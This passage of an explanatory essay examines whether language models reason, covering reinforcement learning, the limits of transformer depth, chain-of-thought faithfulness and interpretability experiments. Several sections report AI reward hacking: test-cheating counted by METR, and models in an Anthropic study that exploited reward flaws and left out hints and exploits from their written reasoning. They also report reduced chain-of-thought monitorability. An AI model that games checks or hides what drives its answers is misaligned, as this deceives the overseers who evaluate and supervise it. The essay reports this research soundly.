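Zhang and colleagues ran another test relevant to the idea that reinforcement learning just exaggerates the base model's preferences. They used a method that approximates raising the probability of every complete solution to the fourth power, so that a solution twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. This gave 18% to 27% of the gain from training on an easier set of problems, depending on the model, but no consistent improvement on AIME. The method worked less well on long solutions, which more often ended in repetition or without an answer, so a better version might do more.

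With 256 attempts, the base model and the trained model solved almost the same share of problems (61.6% and 61.4%), as Yue and colleagues would expect. The combination solved 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model might be due to chance. The result suggests that the useful choices a model learns can be separated from the loss of variety that comes with them. It doesn't prove that training created solutions the base model could never have written, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim it does.

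### What carries over to the strongest systems

All these experiments used models with between 3 billion and 32 billion weights, and the teams' own training runs were short by the standards of the large companies. Some findings depend on the arithmetic of the algorithm and should hold at any size, such as the fact that GRPO gets no signal from a group of attempts that all fail. But a larger model will fail on different problems, and its developers can draw bigger groups, choose problems more carefully and train for longer. Cai and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which long, carefully controlled reinforcement learning did widen the range of problems a model could solve. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that more training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might overcome the limit. Outsiders can't check this for the strongest systems, because the test requires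 the base model and companies rarely release it.

Those systems now solve very difficult problems. FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and its hardest level, Tier 4, is meant to resemble research. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems. It then solved the last remaining problem that no AI system had solved.

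Problems with known answers have a limited range. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI went beyond them and published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, presenting the results as new mathematics. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This is a much stronger check than comparing final answers, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, and mathematicians outside the company had not checked most of the manuscripts at the time of release.

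These achievements show that a system trained by these methods can get far beyond school mathematics, even if pretraining limits what it can do. That contradicts a common reading of the small-model results. It doesn't refute Yue and colleagues, whose claim is about how a model differs from its own base version. Much of GPT-6 Astra's success may come from better pretraining, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how its base model would do with 256 attempts.

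### Scores earned without doing the task

A verifiable reward depends only on what the checking program examines. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts any list of numbers, and the checker tests it on only three lists. A program that recognises those three lists and prints stored answers gets full marks without sorting anything. If the model writes this program during training, GRPO will make programs like it more likely, just as it would for a program that really sorts. Human feedback has a similar flaw, because raters can reward an answer that only seems true.

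The problem also affects how finished systems are measured. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In its post on GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026), METR put the horizon at 11.3 hours or at more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. METR doesn't consider either figure robust.

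Cheating on a test can take considerable skill, so it is not evidence that a model is incapable. But that skill is different from the one the test was meant to measure. To infer competence from a high score, we therefore need to know how the model got it, which usually means reading at least some of its work.

### Eliciting an ability and learning one

Even if Yue and colleagues are right that current training only makes existing solutions more likely, that wouldn't show that language models don't reason. A critic might argue that the training brings out a latent ability rather than teaching the model to reason, but this argument assumes that the base model already had the ability. If the base model could already reason through these problems, it learned to do so earlier, from predicting the next token.

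The critic also has to explain when an ability counts as latent. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so if the software can draw any token, a base model has some chance of writing any text, including proofs that nobody has found yet. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that an astronomical number of random attempts would solve any problem, but reply that their base models succeed within about 1,000 attempts, which a researcher can afford. That is a sensible practical limit, but it depends on the price of computing, which presumably has no bearing on what abilities a model has.

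A high pass@64 also depends partly on the checker. In the earlier example, 64 attempts at problem B produce about three correct answers and 61 incorrect ones. Someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell which three are correct, unless the incorrect answers vary so much that the correct one is the most common. Chen and colleagues advise specifying the system, and here the system that solves 96% of the problems is the base model together with a program that recognises correct answers. After training, the model solves problem A nine times out of ten without that program.

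Whether this improvement is a gain in competence or only in performance depends on what limited the base model. The part of the gain that came from starting with "Alright" looks like better performance, since adding that one word to the input produced it without changing the weights. But most of the gain in Zhang and colleagues' experiment came from choices that depended on the state of the solution, and neither the base model's own ranking of the options nor the simple rules they tried could reproduce those choices.

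Someone who knows how to check for double counting but seldom does it when it matters is worse at combinatorics than someone who does. Knowing when to use a method is part of being able to reason, so on an ability account this training improves a model's competence, at least on the problems where its success becomes reliable. By the same standard, a model that can no longer solve problem B has lost a little competence there.

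The conclusion could be different on a model account of understanding. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Constantin Venhoff and others (2025), which found that reasoning models mainly learn when to use procedures that their base models already have. If so, training may help a model make better use of its grasp of a subject without changing that grasp much.

On long problems, making each step more reliable can greatly raise the chance of reaching a solution. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps and a base model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the whole proof about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 99.9%, the model will complete the proof about 90% of the time. Training can therefore put a proof within practical reach even when the base model could already do each step. Whether each written step contributes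 to the result, as this calculation assumes, is a separate question about how these models use their own text.

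## Computation per word, and what written reasoning steps add

A transformer runs the same number of layers for every token, whether it is answering "What is 2 + 2?" or finishing a proof. A longer input takes more arithmetic, because attention draws on more earlier tokens, but the network does this extra work in parallel, so the number of operations that have to happen one after another stays the same.

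Engineers chose this design for speed. Keller and Eisenmann explain that earlier recurrent networks updated a running summary after each word, so training had to go through a text in order. A transformer can process a whole training document at once, but its design limits what it can work out before it produces a token.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, made this limit precise by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit consists of gates that each turn several inputs of 0 or 1 into one output of 0 or 1. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of them are. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of such gates can solve when, as inputs get longer, the longest path from input to output stays within a fixed length and the number of gates grows no faster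 than some fixed power of the input's length. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers in a single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰.

This class includes some substantial problems, such as multiplying and dividing numbers of any length (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*).

The proof assumes that the network stores each internal value with limited precision, using a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. Doubling the length then adds only a fixed number of bits. Without a limit, a single value could hold unlimited information. For long enough inputs, the assumption allows more precision than real networks have, since they use 16 or 32 bits regardless of length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) extends the result to precision far beyond what is practical.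 Li, Liu and colleagues show that a transformer with a fixed number of bits per value can't even tell whether a sufficiently long string contains an odd or even number of 1s.

A more serious gap is that nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*). P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time, meaning a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Researchers widely believe that P is larger than TC⁰, but if the two were equal, the theorem would rule out very little of practical interest.

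The theorem also concerns solving a problem perfectly for inputs of every length. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that a transformer may easily solve a hard problem when the input is short.

### Five cups

The standard example of a problem believed to lie outside TC⁰ is tracking five objects through a long series of rearrangements. Suppose someone lines up five cups and repeatedly swaps two of them. With three cups, a circuit of fixed depth can work out the final order however many swaps there are. The computer scientist David Barrington proved in 1986 that with five cups, the problem is as hard as any in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰ and includes evaluating logical formulas. If a fixed-depth circuit could follow five cups through any number of swaps, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class.

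A network can combine neighbouring moves of the cups in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, instead of following the cups one move at a time. Eight moves then take three rounds, and 1,000 moves take ten. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that models trained on the task learn versions of this method. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of moves, so a network with a fixed number of layers can't track the cups through a long enough sequence.

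The theorem's limit may apply only to very long sequences of moves. If each round took two layers, a network with 40 layers could in principle handle about a million moves. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why a large model might lose track after 50 swaps. At that length, whether training has found a good method matters far more.

Shallow networks reach the limit much sooner. Li, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers to compose rearrangements of five objects and answer with one number from 1 to 5. Most networks that had to answer directly were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing.

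### Writing down the order

The obstacle disappears if the network writes down the order after every move:

| Move | Order written down |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap places 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| Swap places 2 and 5 | C E A D B |
| Swap places 3 and 4 | C E D A B |
| Swap places 1 and 2 | E C D A B |

The network needs only the row above and the latest move to write the last row. Five cups have 120 possible orders and ten possible swaps, so each step is one of 1,200 cases. The task stays the same size whether there have been four moves or four thousand, provided that the network can find the right row and move.

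Writing out reasoning steps helps because results otherwise move only upward through the layers. A value computed in layer 10 can affect layer 11 and above, for the same token or a later one, but not layer 9. A written token goes back in at layer 1, so all the layers can work on it. In a network with 40 layers, writing 1,000 tokens allows up to about 40,000 layers of computation, each using the result of the one before.

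In the experiment by Li, Liu and colleagues, networks that wrote out the intermediate results solved the problem well, even with few layers. Their training examples included those results, so they also had more information to learn from. The researchers therefore trained other networks to predict the same results without reading them back in. Those networks did not solve the problem well, so the extra information alone doesn't explain the improvement.

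Writing more text isn't enough by itself to improve a model's answers. Li, Liu and colleagues cite an earlier test in which a model wrote a row of dots as long as the solution would have been, and did no better than when it answered immediately. The dots gave the model extra passes through the layers, but they carried no intermediate result back to the first layer.

### How far more steps can go

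Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power depends on the number of tokens it writes before answering:

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most slightly more |
| Proportional to n | At least every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the five cups |
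| Up to any fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems in P |

The last two rows require small changes to the standard design. Every row describes what a model could do with some setting of its weights. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps, as in the last row, is probably impractical.

In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The chain of thought serves as the machine's memory, with each token recording one step: the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the network adds up all the past moves to get that position, looks for the last time the machine was there, and reads off the symbol it wrote.

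In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) prove that transformers can solve more problems as their budget of reasoning steps grows. For any reasonable budget r(n) of at least n steps, and any ε above zero, there are problems that a transformer can solve with r(n)¹⁺ᵋ steps but not with any fixed multiple of r(n). For instance, n² steps are enough for some problems that even 1,000n steps can't solve for all inputs. The proof uses an established theorem about ordinary computers, so it doesn't depend on the unproved belief that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹.

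### Expressing a method and learning it

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that gradient descent will find them. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) asked which written methods a transformer can learn from short examples and then apply to longer ones. Under an idealised model of training, with a fixed vocabulary and standard ways of marking positions, they found that these methods solve only problems in TC⁰. Writing out steps lets a transformer express much more, but this advantage may not extend to problems longer than those in its training.

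Finding the right place in the text is one obstacle to solving problems longer than those in training. To write the order of the cups after the 701st move, the network has to find that move, although it may never have seen more than 100 moves in training. Kraus and colleagues give each place its own label and use the same labels in the chain of thought. The chain also records each change to a value instead of just the new value, so the network can work out the current value by counting changes. The researchers prove that, with an unlimited supply of labels, a transformer can learn to imitate any Turing machine in a way that extends to longer problems. In their experiments, labels and records of changes also helped small transformers with longer problems.

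How much written steps help depends on their format as well as their number. A model that fails on a long problem may use too few steps, or it may have learned a format that stops working at that length.

### Steps without words

A network can also get more sequential computation without writing anything. A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers several times before it chooses a token. The number of loops can grow much more slowly than the problem. In the example of the five cups, about ten rounds of pairing cover 1,000 moves, and 20 cover a million. In 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a looped language model with 3.5 billion weights that can run more loops when a question needs more computation.

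Another method feeds the network's final vector back in as the next input without first turning it into a token. Shibo Hao and colleagues tested this in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). A vector can carry far more information than a token, which carries at most about 17 bits when chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000.

Another possibility is to return to step-by-step updating. State-space models are networks that keep a running summary of what they have read. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) reports that a modified version learned to compose rearrangements with a single layer. It was an open question whether such designs would be practical for large language models.

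These methods weaken any objection that depends on fixed depth. They also make the model's intermediate results harder to inspect, because there is no text for a person to read.

### The dispute over long puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), from Apple, became the best-known argument that reasoning models break down on long problems. It used four puzzles whose difficulty the researchers could raise gradually. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023.

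Shojaee and colleagues compared models that write long chains of thought with similar models that don't. On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero. As puzzles approached this level of difficulty, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. The researchers concluded that current methods may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

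Alex Lawsen objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that some of the tests were impossible to pass. A full solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves, or more than 300,000 tokens at ten tokens per move, and the limit was 64,000. In a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people across a river, the versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, yet the models were marked as failing them. When Lawsen instead asked for a program to print the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one.

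These objections undermine the results for the largest puzzles, but not all of the evidence. The ten-disk solution would fit within the token limit at ten tokens per move. One model that reliably solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, failed on a river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11. Neither the token limit nor the impossible puzzles can explain that failure. Writing a program for the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise, so a model's success at it is weak evidence that the model can work out an unfamiliar solution.

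Strict scoring can also make a gradual decline look like a collapse. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right will complete 1,023 moves without error about 36% of the time, but will almost never complete 32,767. So a model could score zero on a very long puzzle even if it uses a correct method and only slips occasionally.

Later tests separated carrying out a method from discovering it. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of numbers to look up and add to a running total, which required no planning. GPT-5 completed more than 1,000 steps in a single response when it wrote out its reasoning. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They had a small model work out one move per call and chose each move by a vote among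 several answers. But they supplied the strategy, and software kept track of the disks, so the result doesn't show that the model could plan and complete the puzzle alone.

Newer systems also manage much longer practical tasks, if METR's uncertain time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is even roughly right. Shojaee and colleagues tested particular models and puzzles under particular limits in 2025, so the collapse they found doesn't measure how far written reasoning can go. The short river puzzle is still an example of uneven ability.

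### Do the written steps produce the answer?

The theory shows what written steps can do, but not that any particular chain of thought is doing it, since a model might reach an answer immediately and then write plausible steps. A chain is causally effective if changing it would change the answer, and faithful if it accurately describes what led to the answer. A causally effective chain can still be unfaithful because it leaves out something important.

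Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how much a model's reasoning chain affects its answer. They cut each chain after every token, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its original answer with its probability after the full chain. If the two already match near the start, the rest of the chain has little effect on the answer. They also tested whether another model reached the same conclusion from the chain alone, with the answer removed, as it did when it also saw the question.

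They applied both tests to the small model Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of task, before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The measure of causal effect fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1, close to no effect, on 18. The measure of whether the chain was sufficient by itself fell on 17. On a task about manipulating a table of numbers, for example, the model's accuracy could rise while its chain shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate tables.

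The measure of causal effect averages over all the places where the chain could be cut, so it can miss words that mattered. If the first few words settled the answer and a long explanation followed, the score would be low. But another experiment, in which the researchers trained separate models to answer directly without any reasoning, supports their interpretation. On tasks where both measures had ended low, these models did about five percentage points better on average than the models trained to reason. On the other tasks, the models trained to reason did 18 points better. So the chains seem to have contributed little on some tasks and helped on others.

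The training doesn't have to produce idle chains. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on a few worked solutions from a stronger model that left out the final answers. With 64 solutions per task, the measure of causal effect rose to about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without the solutions, and final accuracy was also higher. Rewarding chains directly for being effective or sufficient also improved them without lowering accuracy.

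Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint had probably influenced it. In those cases, the researchers checked whether the model's chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

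Reinforcement learning on correct answers made disclosure more common at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. The team also trained models on tasks with a deliberate flaw that let them earn rewards without solving the problem. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six set-ups they mentioned it in their written reasoning less than 2% of the time.

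These results are strong evidence that a chain of thought can omit a decisive influence on the answer. They are weaker evidence about whether the network uses the rest of the chain, because it can easily use a hint without writing out any steps but may be unable to do a long calculation without them. If a task like the five cups has more moves than the network can combine in a single pass, something in the written text has to carry the intermediate results.

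That text may still be unclear to a reader. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra had decreased. Monitorability is how well a person or another program can detect what a model is doing, such as exploiting a faulty test, by reading its chain of thought. A decrease makes the chain less useful for supervision, but it doesn't show that the chain contributes less to the answer. A mathematician's private shorthand may likewise be essential to a calculation and unreadable to everyone else.

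### Can a network of fixed depth reason?

Some critics argue that a transformer cannot reason, even in principle, because it has a fixed number of layers. In the form of argument described earlier, F is the fixed number of layers and X is the ability to carry out as many dependent steps as a problem needs. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a single pass through a transformer does lack X.

The conclusion doesn't extend to a model that writes and rereads its own steps, which Merrill and Sabharwal explicitly exclude from their 2022 result. Even if only the single pass counts as the model, the argument depends on the premise that reasoning requires an unlimited number of steps. By the earlier definition, three steps are enough if they are relevant to the conclusion and affect it. A network with 40 layers has room for three steps, but researchers would have to examine its internal activity to find out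 whether it uses them.

A model that answers without written reasoning steps can be compared to a person working without paper. Few people could follow five cups through 1,000 described swaps in their heads, but they could do it with pencil and paper by writing down the order after each swap. We don't conclude from this that people can't reason, or that the paper does the reasoning for them.

People and standard transformers differ in how they get extra time to work on a problem. A person can consider a difficult move for a minute before writing anything, because activity in the brain feeds back on itself. A standard transformer gets more sequential steps only by producing more tokens. This limits how much reasoning it can do between two words but does not rule such reasoning out, and looped networks reduce the difference.

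### Do written steps only imitate reasoning?

Models solve more problems when a user asks them to think step by step. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* argues that the request leads them to produce text that mimics how people set out their reasoning, and that such text often accompanies correct solutions in the training data. On this account, the model "is not suddenly performing real deduction."

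Some evidence fits this view. Li, Liu and colleagues cite studies in which worked examples improved a model's answers even when the examples' steps were wrong, which suggests that the model was partly picking up a format. Yu and colleagues found chains of reasoning steps that also look like imitation, because the model could do about as well without them.

But a network can learn to write reasoning steps by imitation and still use them to reach its answer. A child may learn long division by copying the layout in a textbook, and the columns of figures still help the child reach the answer. In the five-cup experiment, the networks learned the intermediate orders from examples, yet those orders were relevant to the result and necessary for getting it reliably. A critic who says this isn't reasoning needs to name a further condition, such as grasping why each step follows. At least on the definition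 used here, the claim that chains of thought only imitate reasoning is roughly right about some chains and wrong about others.

People also give explanations that don't match the causes of their choices. In an experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005), participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking participants for their reasons. Participants missed most of the swaps and explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. Being wrong about why they made one choice isn't evidence that they never reason.

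The parallel with language models is imperfect because those participants explained a choice they had already made. A model writes its chain of thought before its answer and uses it as input, so the chain can influence the answer, whereas a later explanation can't. Researchers can also cut or rewrite the chain and run the same model again, which they can't do with a person's train of thought. In an individual case, that kind of test is better evidence of whether the steps influenced the answer than how convincing they sound.

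## What training builds inside the network

A transformer can reach an answer without writing any steps, so its text is only part of the evidence about how it works. The rest is its internal activity, the long lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. Researchers can record all of these numbers and change any of them. Many sceptics expect little from studying them because they think a neural network only fits a curve to its data.

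### Curve fitting

Freeborn accepts the claim as literally true, citing the surface of flat pieces described earlier. The surface has pieces because each ReLU unit is on when its total is positive and off otherwise. While the same units stay on, every layer computes only weighted sums, so the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and its graph is flat. When the input changes enough to switch a unit on or off, the formula changes and the graph bends. For example, two units can compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the absolute value of x, whose graph is two straight lines meeting at zero. Training adjusts the slopes of the pieces and the places where they join. Language models also contain attention, and many use smoother functions than ReLU, so their pieces are curved. Training still fits one enormous formula to data.

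This leaves open how the network computes the curve. A calculator that adds and a device that looks up sums in a table have the same graph over the range the table covers. Similarly, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that mathematical descriptions of language models in general fit a model equally well whether it uses a reliable general procedure or a fragile rule of thumb.

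Freeborn cites work by Randall Balestriero and colleagues (2021), who found that when inputs consist of more than about 100 numbers, a new input almost never falls inside the region that the training examples enclose. People who call networks curve fitters often mean that they can only fill the gaps between training examples, which is usually false in the plainest sense of "between". For example, suppose 1,000 training examples and one new example each consist of 3,000 independent random values. Each new value has a 99.8% chance of lying between the lowest and highest training values for its position, but the chance that all 3,000 do is only about 0.25%.

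Real images are far from random, though, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. François Chollet has suggested that a network may still be filling gaps within the much smaller, structured region that natural data occupy. Freeborn thinks both views are probably right.

### Memorising and generalising

A curve fitted to data can follow the underlying pattern or just pass through every point. Older statistical theory suggested that large networks would memorise their training examples, because a network with more weights than examples can, in principle, use some of its weights for each one and get them all right without finding any pattern.

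In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that ordinary image networks can memorise their training labels. They labelled a collection of photographs at random, so that a frog might be labelled "truck", and the networks learned every label. A network trained this way can only guess the labels of new photographs. Yet networks of the same design did well on new photographs after training on the correct labels. Evidently a network that can memorise everything doesn't have to do so, and theories based on counting weights couldn't explain why.

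In many experiments, as a network grows, its error on new examples falls, rises until the network is just large enough to fit every training example, and then falls again. Researchers call this double descent. Textbooks describe only the first fall and the rise, which they attribute to larger networks fitting the noise in their data. A common explanation for the second fall is that a network just large enough to fit every noisy point has to bend its curve sharply to do so, while a larger network can fit them all in many ways, and gradient descent tends to find one of the simpler ones.

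Researchers now think that networks both memorise and generalise. Freeborn reports a broad consensus that successful networks use a small part of their capacity to store training examples, and that many of their successes come from learning general patterns. People have extracted passages of training text word for word from language models, but such passages are a tiny share of what the models write.

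Freeborn uses compression to distinguish the two. A rule captures a pattern if the rule and its exceptions together take less space to write down than the data. For example, a table of sums for the numbers from 0 to 112 has 12,769 entries, while the rule for adding fits on one line. On his account, compression isn't sufficient for understanding, because a network can compress its data with a bad shortcut. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, the rule "grass means cow" summarises the labels very well but misses a cow on a beach.

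Some networks move from memorising to generalising partway through training. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues described networks that learned all the training examples for an arithmetic task, kept failing on new examples for a long time, and then quite suddenly got nearly all of them right. Researchers call this grokking. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), someone discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. Researchers can't tell from the test scores alone what changed inside the network.

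### Reading the activity and changing it

Any probe, including the truth probes described earlier, may find information that the network never uses. Similarly, someone could work out the time of day from the shadows on a factory floor, even though none of the machines respond to the shadows.

Researchers can show whether a network uses information only by changing the activity that carries it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages without naming the language. In each of four kinds of task, they could read the language's name from the model's activity about equally often. They then replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the pattern for "French".

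After the intervention, the model answered "French" when the researchers asked which language the passage was in, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when they asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. So the same readable pattern affected only some tasks, and the researchers couldn't have found this without intervening.

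Interventions can mislead too. Beckmann and Queloz describe a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active in response to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to photographs of it. When researchers held the pattern at ten times its usual maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. This shows that the pattern can control the output, but because it never gets that strong in normal use, the experiment may not reveal what it normally does.

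Removing a component can also have little effect because others take over. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". If researchers suppress one of the parts that copy the name, later parts compensate. The most convincing interventions therefore make a moderate change and produce the new answer a hypothesis predicts.

### Adding on a circle

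Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out in detail what one small transformer had learned when it grokked addition modulo 113. In this kind of addition, the count starts again at zero after 112, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. The network represented each number as an angle and added by rotating.

The method is easier to follow with 12 numbers. To add 8 and 7 on a circle where each step is 30°, the network places 8 at 240° and 7 at 210°. The angles add up to 450°, a full turn plus 90°, which is the position of 3. The network doesn't need to subtract 12, because a full turn leads back to the same position. It combines the sines and cosines of the angles using a rule from school trigonometry, cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, and the matching rule for sines.

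It then has to turn the final position back into a number. It scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The correct answer, 3, scores 1, but 2 and 4 score 0.87, so a small error could tip the result. The network solves this problem by using several circles with different step sizes and adding the scores. Here is the effect of adding a circle with steps of 150°:

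| Possible answer | Score with steps of 30° | Score with steps of 150° | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 or 11 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 or 10 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The correct answer now scores 1 point higher than the next-best answer, instead of 0.13. When Nanda and colleagues removed the rotating components from the real network, it could no longer add, while removing other activity did little harm.

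They also found that grokking is less sudden than it looks. The rotation method developed gradually while memorised answers still dominated the output, and the score on new sums jumped only when training removed those answers. Training steadily pushed the weights to be small, which favoured the rotation method because it was more compact.

That network only did addition, but Queloz and Beckmann report that Sheridan Feucht and colleagues (2026) found something similar in Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model with 8 billion weights. A group of 28 neurons in one layer handles ordinary sums as well as questions about months, weekdays and hours. When asked for the month eight months after June, the model turns June into 6, adds 8 to get 14, and only later converts 14 into February. Its circles have 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 places, and none has 12, the number of months. On the circle with five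 places, 14 has the same position as 4, 9 and 19, and the larger circles distinguish between them.

### Boards, maps and orbits

Besides rules such as addition, language describes situations that change. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) studied a simple case with Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Nobody gave it the rules or told it there was a board. After training on millions of randomly generated games, it proposed an illegal move only about 0.01% of the time. It did nearly as well on games with an opening the researchers had left out of its training, so it can't simply have memorised games.

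Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activity, and the best ones were wrong about 1.7% of the time. They then changed the activity so that a probe would read, for instance, a black piece where there had been a white one. The network's predictions shifted to moves legal on the altered board, even for boards that can't arise in a real game, so the network was using its record of the board to predict moves.

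The simplest kind of probe had done poorly at telling black pieces from white. Nanda and others later found that it worked well when it was trained to tell "mine" from "my opponent's" instead. Those categories suit the network's task better, because it has to predict moves for both players in turn. A probe may therefore fail even when the network contains the information, because the researchers chose the wrong categories.

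Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) reached a much less favourable verdict on models trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, concluding that even the best one was very far from having recovered the city's map. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a series of turns. The best model made legal turns 99% of the time, but when the researchers drew the map that its routes implied, it included streets that could not exist. The model's performance also fell sharply when they forced it to take detours.

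In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined that model's activity and found a good map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position at least 90% of the time. To test whether the model used the map, they placed a taxi one move from its destination and changed its encoded position to another intersection that was also one move away, but in a different direction. In 93% of 200 cases, the model chose the turn that would have been right from the new position. When they inserted a random intersection instead, it chose that turn in 8% of cases.

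The errors came from the model losing track of its position. It stores the 4,516 intersections as overlapping patterns, an arrangement called superposition. Training included very few long rides that were still far from the destination. On these rides, the signal for the true position weakened, and the signal for another intersection could become stronger. Mistaking one intersection for another often did no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

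This model had learned from routes that wandered randomly around the city. A second model of the same size, trained with the same next-token loss on near-shortest routes, mostly lacked a usable map. Its position could be read reliably for only 17.1% of intersections, and it completed 0.2% of the rides with forced detours, compared with 63.1% for the first model. Vafa and colleagues' verdict fits this second model well. The two models differed in their training routes, and comparing them shows that next-token prediction neither guarantees nor prevents an internal map.

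A study of planetary orbits gives stronger evidence against the models. Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted their positions very accurately. They then trained it a little more to output the force on each planet. A system that predicted orbits from Newton's law of gravitation should have learned this easily. The model's answers were poor, and the formula that best fit them was nonsense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

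However, predicting orbits doesn't require knowing about forces. Freeborn points out that Johannes Kepler did it with ellipses before Newton explained why orbits have that shape, and he credits Kepler with real though shallower understanding. The transformer may have learned something similar, and a test of its outputs can't rule that out, just as the distorted street map didn't rule out an accurate one inside the network. But the test did show that whatever the model had learned about orbits helped little with a closely related question, which a physicist's grasp of gravitation would have helped to answer.

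### Unspoken steps in Claude

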